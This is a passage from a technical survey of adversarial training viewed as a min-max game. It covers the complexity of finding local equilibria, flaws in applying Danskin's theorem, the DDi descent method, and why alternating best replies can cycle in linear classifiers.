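Daskalakis and colleagues call a pair (θ\*, δ\*) an approximate local equilibrium if neither player can gain ε or more by moving a distance of at most r. How strict this condition is depends on the loss's steepest slope, G, and the fastest rate at which its gradient changes, L.

- If r < ε/G, every pair qualifies, because such a short move can't change the loss by ε.
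- If r < √(2ε/L), at least one such pair always exists.
- If r is as large as the action sets, the definition is that of an ordinary approximate Nash equilibrium. There may be none, and deciding whether there is one is NP-hard, even for a fixed ε.

In the guessing game, G is about 2.83 and L is 4. With ε = 0.01, every pair is a local equilibrium for r below 0.0035, and at least one local equilibrium is certain to exist for r up to 0.07. One is (½, ½), where the loss is 0. From there, the attacker gains only 0.0049 by moving 0.07, but 0.25 by jumping to an endpoint.

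The existence proof considers a map that gives each player one gradient step and then projects the result back into the allowed sets. The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some pair where it is. Such a pair is a first-order Nash equilibrium. In the approximate version used by Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, a pair qualifies if

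(θ − θ\*)ᵀ ∇_θ f(θ\*, δ\*) ≥ −ε and (δ − δ\*)ᵀ ∇_δ f(θ\*, δ\*) ≤ ε

for every allowed θ and δ. In words, the slope at the pair promises neither player a gain of more than ε. If f is concave in δ, the attacker really can't gain more than ε. Otherwise the learner knows only that an attacker who moves a distance r gains at most ε + ½Lr², which for a large r is no reassurance.

*Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) gives a game whose only first-order Nash equilibrium is a poor choice for the learner. The loss is f = θδ − δ³/3, the learner may choose any θ, and the attacker chooses δ between −2 and 2. The first-order equilibrium is (0, 0), where both gradients vanish. It isn't a local Nash equilibrium, because the attacker can raise the loss by lowering δ slightly, and there are no other candidates, so the game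 has no local Nash equilibrium. At θ = 0, the attacker can raise the loss to 8/3 by playing δ = −2. The learner's best commitment is θ = 1, which limits the loss to 2/3, a quarter as much.

For smooth losses, every local Nash equilibrium and every local minimax point satisfies the first-order conditions, so each is also a first-order equilibrium. Finding either kind is therefore at least as hard as finding a first-order equilibrium.

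### What PPAD means

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though finding it may take very long. The standard example, End-of-a-Line, involves a huge collection of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it. A short program computes the neighbours of any given point. Given one point where a line starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. There must be one, because a line that starts somewhere has to end somewhere. But if the points have 100-bit labels, there are about 10³⁰ points, and following the line could take nearly that many steps.

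PPAD contains every problem that can be efficiently translated into End-of-a-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would let us efficiently solve every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Computing Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete, as is computing Nash equilibria of finite two-player games with general payoffs. An efficient algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would mean PPAD = P, which most researchers doubt.

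Finding a local minimum of a single function is much easier. Projected gradient descent finds an approximate one in a number of steps proportional to L/ε, because each step lowers the loss and the loss can't fall forever. A game with two opposed players has no such measure of progress. For example, if the players of the guessing game take turns and use only the numbers 0 and 1, the loss alternates between 0 and 1 without end.

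### Constraints that tie the players together

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local equilibrium is PPAD-complete for r between √(ε/L) and √(2ε/L). Their proof requires coupled constraints, where one player's choice limits the other's.

*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler proof that makes the role of the coupling clear. The proof uses the loss f = (θ − δ)ᵀF(θ), where F assigns a direction to every point, and requires θ and δ to stay close together. The learner's gradient is F(θ) plus a term proportional to θ − δ, which the constraint keeps small. The attacker's gradient is −F(θ). Since the learner descends and the attacker ascends, both move in roughly the direction −F(θ), so an equilibrium has to be a point where F is zero or the constraints block movement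 in that direction. For some choices of F, finding such a point is PPAD-hard. Without the coupling constraint, the extra term can be large and the proof no longer works.

Coupling can also make moving second a disadvantage, which is impossible when the action sets are separate. Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, give the example x² + y + 1, where x and y lie between −1 and 1 and x + y may not exceed 0. If the minimizing player chooses x first, the value is ¾. If the maximizing player goes first, it chooses y = 1, which leaves x = −1 as the only legal reply, and the value is 3.

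In adversarial training, the limit on each pixel depends on the original image and not on the network's weights. The learner's and attacker's constraints are therefore separate, so the 2021 theorem doesn't apply.

### Hardness with separate action sets

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) closed this gap in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* by proving that finding a first-order equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when each player independently chooses numbers between 0 and 1.

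Hardness proofs for general games often make one player imitate the other. This fails in a zero-sum game, because when one player gains by being close, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead use the distance between the players to represent a bit. Each player assigns a block of numbers to each wire of a logic circuit with loops, and the wire carries a 1 if the two blocks are far apart and a 0 if they are close. At an equilibrium, either all the gates work, which solves a PPAD-hard circuit problem, or the players are close together somewhere they should be apart, and their position there solves a second PPAD-hard problem.

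| Loss | Separate action sets | Coupled convex constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Convex in θ, concave in δ | Efficient | Efficient |
| Non-convex in θ, concave in δ | Efficient for moderate ε | PPAD-hard |
| Non-convex in θ, non-concave in δ | PPAD-hard (2026) | PPAD-hard (2021) |

Several stronger results followed within months. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* shows that any algorithm that accesses the loss only through its values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in the number of variables, even if 1/ε grows only polynomially. This holds whether or not PPAD = P, and however much computation the algorithm does between queries.

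The problem is hard even for simple losses. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that it stays PPAD-hard for quadratic losses without squared terms in which each variable appears in at most three products. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reached a similar result for quadratics at the same time.

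Local equilibria are hard to find even in small games, at least at high accuracy. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that with a single number per player the problem is hard for CLS, a class inside PPAD that includes finding stationary points of one smooth function. An algorithm whose running time grows only with the number of correct digits is therefore unlikely to exist. A grid search can still solve such a game to moderate accuracy, but it is useless for a network with millions of weights.

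### What this implies for trained networks

These theorems rule out a guarantee that gradient descent-ascent, or any other method that uses only loss values and gradients, efficiently finds a first-order equilibrium of every smooth zero-sum game. A guarantee for adversarial training therefore has to use specific properties of the networks or data, as the results for very wide networks do.

The theorems don't show that any particular network is hard to train. Their proofs use losses that encode circuits, and nobody has shown that a network's loss on photographs or emails can take that form. Minimizing a non-convex loss globally is also intractable in the worst case, yet ordinary training works well. Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that hardness is a fundamental reason why GANs and adversarial systems are difficult to train. That may be true, but a worst-case theorem can't establish it,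 and gradient descent-ascent spirals outward even in the game θδ, where the equilibrium is easy to find.

The PPAD-hardness proofs let the accuracy ε shrink as the number of variables grows. It remains open whether the problem is also hard at a fixed, fairly crude accuracy, which may be all that a learner needs.

A theory of typical games would be more informative than a theory of worst cases. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) provides one for large payoff tables with random entries, using methods from statistical physics to predict the average value of the game and how players spread their probabilities. But those games are already easy to solve with mixed strategies, and we can learn little from random tables about a network trained on real data.

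### When the attack region is small

If the loss is concave in the attack, gradient methods find a near-stationary point of the robust loss φ in about ε⁻³ gradient evaluations, or ε⁻² if the loss is strongly concave. Concavity holds when the attacker faces a strong enough penalty or only chooses probabilities for a fixed list of attacks, but not in the usual attack on a neural network.

Ostrovskii and colleagues looked for a different way out. If the attacker had only one possible action, the game would be ordinary minimization, so it should stay easy if the attacker's options are all close together. They replace the loss with its Taylor approximation in the attack, of order k, and solve that game instead. The solution is also nearly stationary for φ if the diameter D of the attack region satisfies, roughly,

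D ≤ C · max{ (k + 1) · (ε²/(λρ_k))^(1/(k+1)), ε/μ }.

Here λ and μ bound how fast the learner's gradient changes with the weights and with the attack, ρ_k bounds how fast the k-th derivative in the attack changes, and C is a numerical constant. The table uses λ = μ = ρ_k = C = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| Order k | Treatment of the attack | Largest diameter | How it shrinks with ε | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
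| 0 | Ignored | 0.01 | ε | Order ε⁻² |
| 1 | Loss is linear in the attack | 0.02 | ε | Order ε⁻² |
| 2 | Loss is quadratic in the attack | 0.14 | ε^(2/3) | Order ε^(−13/3) |

Higher orders would allow larger regions, but they make even the approximate game intractable. The method for order 2 also requires the attack region to be a Euclidean ball. Ostrovskii and colleagues prove that these diameters are close to the best possible for this approach.

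The attack regions used in practice are far larger than those in the table. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to 8/255, the region has a diameter of between 1.7 and 3.5, depending on how many values are already near the end of their range. For MNIST with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the diameter is between 8.4 and 16.8. Ostrovskii and colleagues name adversarial training as a prominent application because attacks must be too small to notice, but an invisible change may still be large when added up over thousands of values.

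The comparison isn't conclusive, since nobody knows λ, μ and ρ_k for a real network, and ReLU networks aren't smooth enough for the theorem. But the case k = 0 suggests that the theorem doesn't cover the interesting attacks. With k = 0, it applies if no attack changes the learner's gradient by more than ε/24, and then the learner might as well train on the original data. The case k = 1 is close to training against a single full-size gradient step, which left the networks of Mądry and colleagues with no resistance to PGD.

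Within its range, the result guarantees the learner that no small change in the weights would quickly reduce the worst damage the attacker could do with any choice in the region. The Taylor approximation also estimates that damage, with an error of at most ρ_k D^(k+1)/(k + 1)!.

### Correlated equilibria and restricted deviations

Another way to avoid the hardness is to look for a distribution over pairs of actions instead of a single pair. Suppose the learner saves every network from a training run together with the attack used against it, and draws one of these pairs at random. Let Φ be a set of rules for modifying an action. The saved pairs form an approximate Φ-equilibrium if neither player could gain more than ε on average by applying one rule from Φ to all of its own saved actions.

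If Φ contains every possible rule, this is a correlated equilibrium. If Φ contains only rules of the form "always play this one action", it is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose the game is zero-sum, and let v be the average loss over the saved pairs. At a coarse correlated equilibrium, no fixed attack can raise the average loss above v against a network drawn at random from the saved pairs, and no fixed network can lower it below v against an attack drawn the same way. Drawing the network and the attack independently therefore gives a mixed Nash equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibria this strong are intractable to find in general, because if the attacker had no influence on the loss, finding one would amount to finding a global minimum.

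*On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) therefore examines smaller sets of rules, including local ones that change an action only slightly. A short calculation shows why local rules can be easy. Take the rule "move every attack a fraction α of the way towards some fixed attack δ′", and let D be the diameter of the attacker's set. If the attacker takes T gradient steps of a suitable size, the slopes along the way promise it an average gain of at most αDG/√T from this rule. The curvature of the loss can add at most ½Lα²D². With r = αD as the longest move the rule can make, the average gain is at most

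rG/√T + ½Lr².

For G = L = 1, r = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.006. The same bound holds for the learner, with its own diameter. The calculation never uses concavity, and the guarantee holds even if the players cycle forever, because it concerns the average over the whole run. Kalavasis and colleagues note that this is how such concepts avoid the hardness results.

The bound guarantees only that shifting all the recorded attacks slightly towards any one target would hardly have helped the attacker. It doesn't limit what the attacker could gain from a completely different attack. In the guessing game, players who start at (½, ½) never move, because both gradients are zero. Their run satisfies the bound perfectly, even though the attacker could gain by jumping to either end.

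## Danskin's theorem and the gradient used in adversarial training

When adversarial training updates the weights θ, it treats the attacked inputs as fixed data. But the worst attack depends on θ, so it may change when the weights do. The usual justification for ignoring this dependence is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966. The theorem is correct, but researchers have drawn conclusions from it that it does not support.

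### The theorem

For one example (x, y), let S\*(θ) be the set of worst-case attacks on the network with weights θ, meaning all the allowed changes δ whose loss equals the robust loss φ(θ). The directional derivative of φ in a direction h is the rate at which φ changes as the weights begin to move along h:

φ′(θ; h) = limit of [φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t as t falls to 0.

Only positive values of t count, so the derivative along h and the derivative along −h are separate quantities. Danskin's theorem, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives in its original form, assumes that the set of allowed attacks is compact and that the loss is continuous and continuously differentiable in θ. Then

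φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S\*(θ) of hᵀ ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y).

A tiny step in θ can't make an attack's loss the largest if it starts clearly below the maximum, so only the worst-case attacks in S\*(θ) determine how fast the robust loss φ changes. In any direction, φ changes at the rate of whichever of their losses rises fastest or falls slowest. A direction therefore lowers φ at a positive rate only if it lowers the loss at every worst-case attack at a positive rate.

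If there is only one worst-case attack at θ, then φ is differentiable there and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at that attack. The ordinary training step then uses the exact gradient of φ.

### A corollary that doesn't follow

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in their Corollary A.2, which states that if the gradient g at any one worst-case attack is nonzero, then −g is a descent direction for φ, even if that attack isn't unique.

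The proof substitutes h = g into Danskin's formula to get φ′(θ; g) ≥ ‖g‖² > 0, so φ increases along g. If φ were smooth, it would then decrease along −g. But φ can have a kink where two attacks both attain the maximum loss, and there it can increase along both g and −g, as |x| does in both directions from 0.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample. Cevher, one of the co-authors, uses a very simple one in the lecture *Mathematics of Data* (2023), the loss θδ with δ between −1 and 1. The robust loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is a worst-case attack. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is 1, but a step in the opposite direction raises |θ|. This disproves the corollary, although θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could help the learner.

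The mistake matters more when a descent direction exists and the gradient misses it. Suppose there are two weights, a and b, and two attacks with losses 2a + b and −a + b, so that

φ(a, b) = max(2a + b, −a + b).

At the origin both losses are 0, and their gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The table shows three possible steps from there, where t is any positive step size.

| Step | Loss at first attack | Loss at second attack | φ |
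|---|---|---|---|
| −t · (2, 1) | −5t | t | t |
| −t · (−1, 1) | t | −2t | t |
| t · (0, −1) | −t | −t | −t |

A descent step using either gradient raises the robust loss φ, however small the step, because the inner product of the two gradients is −1. In general, moving along −g lowers φ at a positive rate exactly when g has a positive inner product with the gradient at every worst-case attack. The direction (0, −1) lowers both losses.

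Optimization researchers already knew about this problem. *Novel reformulations and efficient algorithms for the generalized trust region subproblem* (2017) minimizes the maximum of two quadratic functions and gives a point where the two functions are equal and have gradients (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2). A step in the direction opposite to either gradient raises the maximum, but a step opposite to their average, (0, 0.2), leads straight towards the solution.

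### The shortest vector and DDi

Combining the gradients at the worst-case attacks gives a reliable direction for lowering φ. Let v be the shortest vector in their convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Every vector g in the hull satisfies gᵀv ≥ ‖v‖², because otherwise moving slightly from v towards g would give a shorter vector. A small enough step along −v therefore lowers φ, unless v is zero. The minimax theorem shows that no other direction lowers φ faster per unit of distance.

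In the two-attack example, the hull is the segment from (2, 1) to (−1, 1). Its shortest vector is (0, 1), which is ⅓ of the first gradient plus ⅔ of the second. For |θ| at θ = 0, the hull contains zero, so no direction lowers the robust loss.

Latorre and colleagues based a training method on this idea and called it Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). Nobody can list all the worst-case attacks on a network, so the method uses a few. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe the steps roughly as follows:

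1. Attack each example in the batch several times, starting PGD from different points.
2. Compute one gradient of the batch's average loss for each set of attacks.
3. Find the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length.
4. Rescale it to length 1 and move the weights in the opposite direction.

With three attacks of 40 PGD steps each, an update takes 123 gradient computations, compared with 41 for a single attack. Batches also weaken the guarantee. If each of 100 images has two tied attacks, the batch has 2¹⁰⁰ worst-case combinations, and DDi considers only a few. Its step can lower the loss for each of those and still raise it for a combination that mixes their attacks.

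On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that training was more stable. The early advantage applied to networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over the batch. PGD did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalization, and they say current theory can't explain why. Cevher remarks that the lack of guaranteed descent "does not seem to matter" in practice.

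A later test on text gives another reason for caution. Raina, Cevher and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews and attacked them by replacing words with synonyms. The table shows the percentage of reviews each classifier still labelled correctly. For the last column, the attacker first rescaled the classifier's scores to undo its overconfidence.

| Training | Standard attack | Attack with rescaled scores |
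|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gradients rescaled to length 1 | 53.0 | 21.4 |
| PGD, gradients rescaled to length 1 | 64.5 | 25.2 |
| DDi | 61.1 | 23.1 |

Without rescaled gradients, ordinary training scored 20.4 under the standard attack, so most of DDi's apparent gain came from step 4, which can be added to any training method. Rescaling the gradients made the classifiers almost 100% confident in every prediction, so the attacks had little information about which word changes helped. The CIFAR-10 results may have a different cause, since image and text classifiers behave differently, but a fair comparison would rescale the gradients for PGD as well.

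### How often ties matter

A good defense of using the ordinary gradient is that it exists at almost all weights. Under Danskin's assumptions, φ is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded near every point. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function is differentiable except on a set of weights with zero volume, and random initial weights almost never fall in that set.

Wherever φ is differentiable, the loss gradient with respect to θ at any exact worst-case attack equals ∇φ(θ), even if several attacks tie. Let g be the gradient at one such attack. Danskin's formula implies hᵀg ≤ hᵀ∇φ(θ) for every direction h. Replacing h with −h gives the reverse inequality, so g = ∇φ(θ). In the two-attack example, the corollary fails only on the line a = 0.

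This reply covers infinitesimal steps, but training takes finite ones. Suppose the learner starts just off the line, at (0.01, 0), and uses a step size of 0.1. The table compares the ordinary gradient with the shortest vector in the convex hull of the two gradients.

| Steps taken | Ordinary gradient: (a, b) | φ | Shortest vector: (a, b) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.01, 0) | 0.02 | (0.01, 0) | 0.02 |
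| 1 | (−0.19, −0.1) | 0.09 | (0.01, −0.1) | −0.08 |
| 2 | (−0.09, −0.2) | −0.11 | (0.01, −0.2) | −0.18 |
| 3 | (0.01, −0.3) | −0.28 | (0.01, −0.3) | −0.28 |

The first ordinary step raises φ, even though φ is differentiable at the starting point. With step size η, this happens whenever a is within η/3 of zero, so the problem affects a band around the line a = 0, not just the line itself. Yet after three steps both learners reach the same point, because the ordinary learner has used the first gradient once and the second twice, the same proportions as in the shortest vector. Real losses are more complicated than two planes, but similar averaging over time may be part of why ordinary training works without guaranteed descent.

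Near ties are probably common. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, they found attacks with similar losses that were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. Near ties do harm only if the attacks' gradients with respect to the weights conflict, which this experiment didn't measure. The harm is also smaller when only a few images in a batch are near such a conflict, because the others largely determine the direction of the step.

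### Attacks that fall short

The reply also assumes that the attacker finds an exact worst-case attack, which PGD may not do. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses Danskin's theorem to justify its training step but acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the inner problem isn't solved exactly.

An attack that misses the worst input can stop the learner from improving. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with a single ReLU unit, the loss max(θx′, 0)², and an attacker who chooses x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst attack is x′ = 1, and the robust loss has slope 2. But x′ = 0 is a stationary point for the attacker, and the learner's gradient is zero there. If PGD starts at a random x′, half of its starts are negative. The unit is off at these points, so the attack never moves.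 About half of the learner's updates then leave θ unchanged, but the others still make progress.

In the cosine game, f = 0.2θδ − cos δ, a poor attack can make the learner move θ in the wrong direction. At θ = −0.5, the worst attack is δ ≈ −3.24, with a loss of 1.32, and the robust loss falls as θ rises. An attacker who starts on the positive side finds δ ≈ 3.04, with a loss of 0.69. The gradient at this attack has the opposite sign, so the learner lowers θ and the robust loss rises. The robust loss has no kink at θ = −0.5, so a tie between worst attacks doesn't cause this error.

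Mądry and colleagues respond by restricting the attacker to a smaller region S′ in which the attack that PGD found is the worst. If it is the only worst attack in S′, the gradient step lowers the maximum loss over S′. But in the cosine game, S′ would contain the attacks near 3.04 and leave out the more damaging ones near −3.24, so lowering the maximum loss over S′ doesn't necessarily lower the robust loss.

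In the text experiments, finding strong attacks seemed to matter more than combining many. With three attacks per example, raising the number of PGD steps from three to five increased DDi's accuracy under the corrected attack from 23% to 31%. Using five attacks with five steps each gave 28%. The results varied considerably between runs, so the difference between 31% and 28% may be noise.

### Kinks in the network itself

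Danskin's theorem assumes that the loss has a continuous gradient in θ, which isn't true for ReLU networks. Mądry and colleagues argue that the discontinuities occupy zero volume, so training won't encounter them. That is reasonable for inputs drawn at random, but the attacker chooses the input after seeing the weights, and the best attack may lie exactly on a discontinuity.

Suppose the loss is

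L(θ, δ) = θ/2 − |δ − θ|.

Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value. For any θ within the attacker's range, the best attack is δ = θ, and the robust loss is θ/2, with slope ½. But an attack that ends slightly above θ gives the learner a slope of 3/2, and one that ends slightly below gives −½, which has the wrong sign. This happens at every such θ, so the argument about zero volume doesn't help. If PGD lands on each side equally often, the mean slope is correct.

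*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* also states a version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth losses. This version again uses the convex hull over all the worst-case attacks, but it requires the loss to be Clarke regular. The loss above is not, because its kink in θ is a peak.

Batch normalization takes training even further from the theory because it makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the average robust loss is no longer a sum of separate maxima. The combination on which PGD beat DDi therefore does not satisfy the assumptions behind either method.

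### What holds without guaranteed descent

For smooth networks, a weaker version of the corollary is true. Suppose that, for every attack, ∇_θ L changes by at most ℓ per unit of movement in the weights. Then L + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ for each attack. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² is also convex, which means φ is weakly convex. It can have V-shaped kinks but no sharp peaks.

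If g is the gradient at an attack whose loss is within ε of the maximum, then for every θ′

φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + gᵀ(θ′ − θ) − (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² − ε.

This holds whether or not attacks tie. It implies that a small step along −g brings the learner closer to any θ′ that is sufficiently better than θ, even if the step raises φ. In the two-attack example, φ is −1 at (0, −1). A step of −0.1 · (2, 1) from the origin raises φ to 0.1 but shortens the distance to (0, −1) from 1 to about 0.92.

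Theorem 31 of Jin and colleagues turns this into a convergence guarantee. The learner repeatedly finds an attack within ε of the worst and takes a gradient step of size γ/√(T + 1), where T + 1 is the number of steps. To measure progress, they use a smoothed version of the robust loss, the Moreau envelope,

φ̃(θ) = min over θ′ of [φ(θ′) + ℓ‖θ′ − θ‖²].

The average of ‖∇φ̃(θ)‖² over the run is then at most

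2(Δ + ℓG²γ²) / (γ√(T + 1)) + 4ℓε.

Here G is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and Δ is the initial value of φ̃ minus the lowest possible robust loss. If the gradient of φ̃ is small, there are nearby weights where the shortest vector in the hull is also small. The ordinary method thus approaches the points where DDi would stop, without computing a hull.

The guarantee depends heavily on the quality of the attacks. With Δ, ℓ, G and γ all equal to 1 and exact attacks, about 160,000 steps bring the bound on the average squared gradient down to 0.01. If the attacks fall short by 0.1, the bound never drops below 0.4. The proof still works if ε is the average shortfall over the run, so occasional failures have a limited effect. But nobody can measure the shortfall for a large network, and ℓ may be far greater than 1. The bound also concerns cross-entropy, which can fall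 without reducing errors, and a nearly stationary point of φ need not be an equilibrium.

### A penalty that leaves one worst attack

Another way to rescue the corollary is to change the game so that ties can't occur. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the hard limit on the attacker with a penalty. With a squared penalty, the learner minimizes the average of

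φ_σ(θ) = max over δ of [L(θ, x + δ, y) − ½σ‖δ‖²].

If σ exceeds κ, the loss's largest upward curvature in the input, the attacker's objective is strongly concave and has exactly one best attack. Then φ_σ is differentiable everywhere, and the gradient computed at that attack is the gradient of φ_σ. If the loss is smooth, every sufficiently small step against a nonzero gradient lowers φ_σ.

Small errors in the attack also cause only small errors in the learner's gradient. An attack whose penalized loss is within ε of the maximum lies within √(2ε/(σ − κ)) of the best attack. If ∇_θ L changes by at most β per unit change in the input, the learner's gradient is off by at most β times that distance. For β = 1, σ − κ = 1 and ε = 0.005, the error is at most 0.1. The curvature condition requires a smooth network, so Sinha and colleagues use smooth activations instead of ReLU.

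Minimizing φ_σ also limits the average loss caused by attackers who ignore the penalty. If the average of ½‖δᵢ‖² over the training examples is at most r, the average loss under attack is at most the average of φ_σ plus σr. This bound holds for any σ, but it is loose when σ is large unless r is small. Sinha and colleagues therefore claim only moderate levels of robustness.

The penalty can break a tie between attacks by making it optimal not to attack. In the cosine game at θ = 0, the attacks π and −π tie, each with a loss of 1. The curvature of −cos δ is at most 1, so σ = 1.1 is enough to guarantee a single best attack. That attack is δ = 0, where the loss is −1, so the learner trains without any attack.

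## Whether adversarial training reaches an equilibrium

Adversarial training reaches a Nash equilibrium if the current model and the latest attack are ever best replies to each other. This never happens in the guessing game, which has no pure equilibrium. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can fail to reach a pure equilibrium even when the game has one, no matter how long it runs.

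### A weight that changes sign forever

The learner uses a linear classifier with weights w and minimizes the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx), plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². The attacker can move every feature of every example by up to ε. Feature i has mean μᵢ in the positive class and −μᵢ in the negative class, and the features are independent given the label. A feature is non-robust, or weak, if |μᵢ| is at most ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relationship with the label.

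Balcan and colleagues study a form of adversarial training in which both players reply optimally. The attacker's best reply is δ = −yε · sign(w), which pushes every feature as far as possible in the harmful direction. The learner then trains a new classifier on the perturbed data until it can't improve.

The learner's and attacker's best replies can cycle even with a single weak feature. Suppose the feature equals 0.01 for every positive example and −0.01 for every negative one, the attacker can move it by 0.02, and λ is 0.01. If the learner starts with a positive weight, the attack moves the positive examples to −0.01 and the negative ones to 0.01, so the learner's best reply is w = −1. The attacker then pushes the other way, which puts the positive examples at 0.03, and the learner's best reply is w = 3. The next attack moves the positive examples back to −0.01, so the weight keeps alternating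 between −1 and 3.

With any number of features, a weak feature whose weight is positive in one round has a zero or negative weight in the next, and vice versa. The weights could still converge if those on weak features shrank towards zero. Balcan and colleagues show that this can fail to happen for data with one strong feature and many weak ones. If there are enough weak features, λ is large enough, and ε is more than twice each weak feature's average, every new classifier puts a substantial share of its weight on weak features, so training never converges.

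### Why the equilibrium attack stops halfway

In the one-feature example, the attacker can do better in the long run by moving the feature by only 0.01. The feature is then 0 for both classes, so it carries no information about the class, and the learner's best reply is w = 0. All attacks are equally ineffective against w = 0, so the attacker has no reason to change either, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

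The same construction works in general. The equilibrium attack pushes each strong feature by the full ε but moves each weak feature only until its average is zero in both classes. Pushing a weak feature further would make it informative again, with its sign reversed. The coin toss in the guessing game has a similar role, since the attacker is indifferent between several replies and picks the one the learner cannot exploit.

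Alternating best replies can't find this attack. As long as a weak feature has a nonzero weight, the attacker's best reply is the full push. Once the weight is zero, every push is equally good, so the attacker has no reason to choose the one that centres the feature. Under the formula above, the attacker doesn't push a feature with zero weight, so even a learner who starts at the equilibrium classifier will generally use weak features again in the next round.

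All equilibria of this game have the same classifier, which gives every weak feature a weight of zero. In a zero-sum game, combining one player's action from one equilibrium with the other player's action from another also gives an equilibrium. So if u and v are both equilibrium classifiers, both are best replies to the attack paired with u. But the strongly convex penalty allows only one best reply to any attack, so u = v. The attack need not be unique, because some examples have zero loss whatever the attacker does to them.

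The equilibrium classifier is also the learner's best commitment, so the learner can find it without simulating the game. It substitutes the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimizes

E[max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx + ε‖w‖₁)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This is an ordinary convex problem, which Balcan and colleagues call optimal adversarial training. Their equilibrium doesn't conflict with the result of Pinot and colleagues that no pure equilibrium exists against a penalized attacker, because such an attacker wouldn't move examples whose predictions stay the same.

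### What happened in the experiments

Balcan and colleagues first tested both methods on 10,000 artificial training examples. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak features. Each weak feature is Gaussian, with an average of 0.01 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker can move every feature by 0.02.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
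|---|---|---|
| Alternating replies | 100% | 0% |
| Worst attack substituted directly | 70% | 70% |

The sum of the weak features almost always gives the right label on clean data, since it averages 20 in the label's direction with a standard deviation of 0.45, but the attack changes that average to −20. The classifier trained by alternating replies gave some weak features positive weights and others negative weights, and the positive ones were larger, as in the one-feature example. If half of the weights were 3 and half were −1, the classifier would be right on clean data, but an attacker could make every weak feature count toward the wrong label.

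The equilibrium classifier ignores the weak features, which lowers its accuracy on clean data by 30 percentage points. If a fraction q of all inputs is attacked, the other classifier's accuracy is 1 − q, so the equilibrium classifier is more accurate only when q exceeds 30%.

A second test used a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, and the learner took five gradient steps per round. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 64/255, direct substitution reached about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, compared with about 20% for alternating replies. With a limit of 96/255, the figures were about 50% and 0%, and with 128/255 both classifiers failed completely.

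### One gradient step per round

The gap nearly disappeared when the learner took only one gradient step per round. With two steps, alternating training's accuracy under attack fell by 10 points, and with three it fell by almost 20. For a linear classifier, one gradient step against the exact worst attack is the same calculation as one gradient step on the directly substituted loss, which explains the one-step result that Balcan and colleagues call surprising. The methods differ only from the second step on, when alternating training keeps using an outdated attack.

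In the one-feature example, a learner starts at w = 3 and takes plain gradient steps of size 1, with a fresh attack before each step. The weight reaches zero after about 140 rounds and then stays between −0.01 and 0.03, close to its equilibrium value. The attack keeps switching direction, but the weight no longer moves far enough in any one round for this to matter.

The cycling theorem is less relevant to ordinary adversarial training of neural networks, which takes one step per attack, than to a security company that repeatedly collects evasions of its current detector and retrains fully on those alone. Keeping the old attacks helps. In the one-feature example, if the learner replies to the average of all past attacks, a method known as fictitious play, the attacker ends up pushing against the label three quarters of the time and with it one quarter of the time. The average push is 0.01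 against the label, which is the equilibrium attack, and the learner's weight tends to zero.

Small steps don't remove every such problem. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes robust overfitting, the late loss of robustness described earlier, to networks memorizing non-robust features after the learning rate drops. It also notes that earlier equilibrium results for adversarial training cover only toy models, such as linear classifiers, so for networks one has to examine each player separately.

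### How good a reply PGD finds

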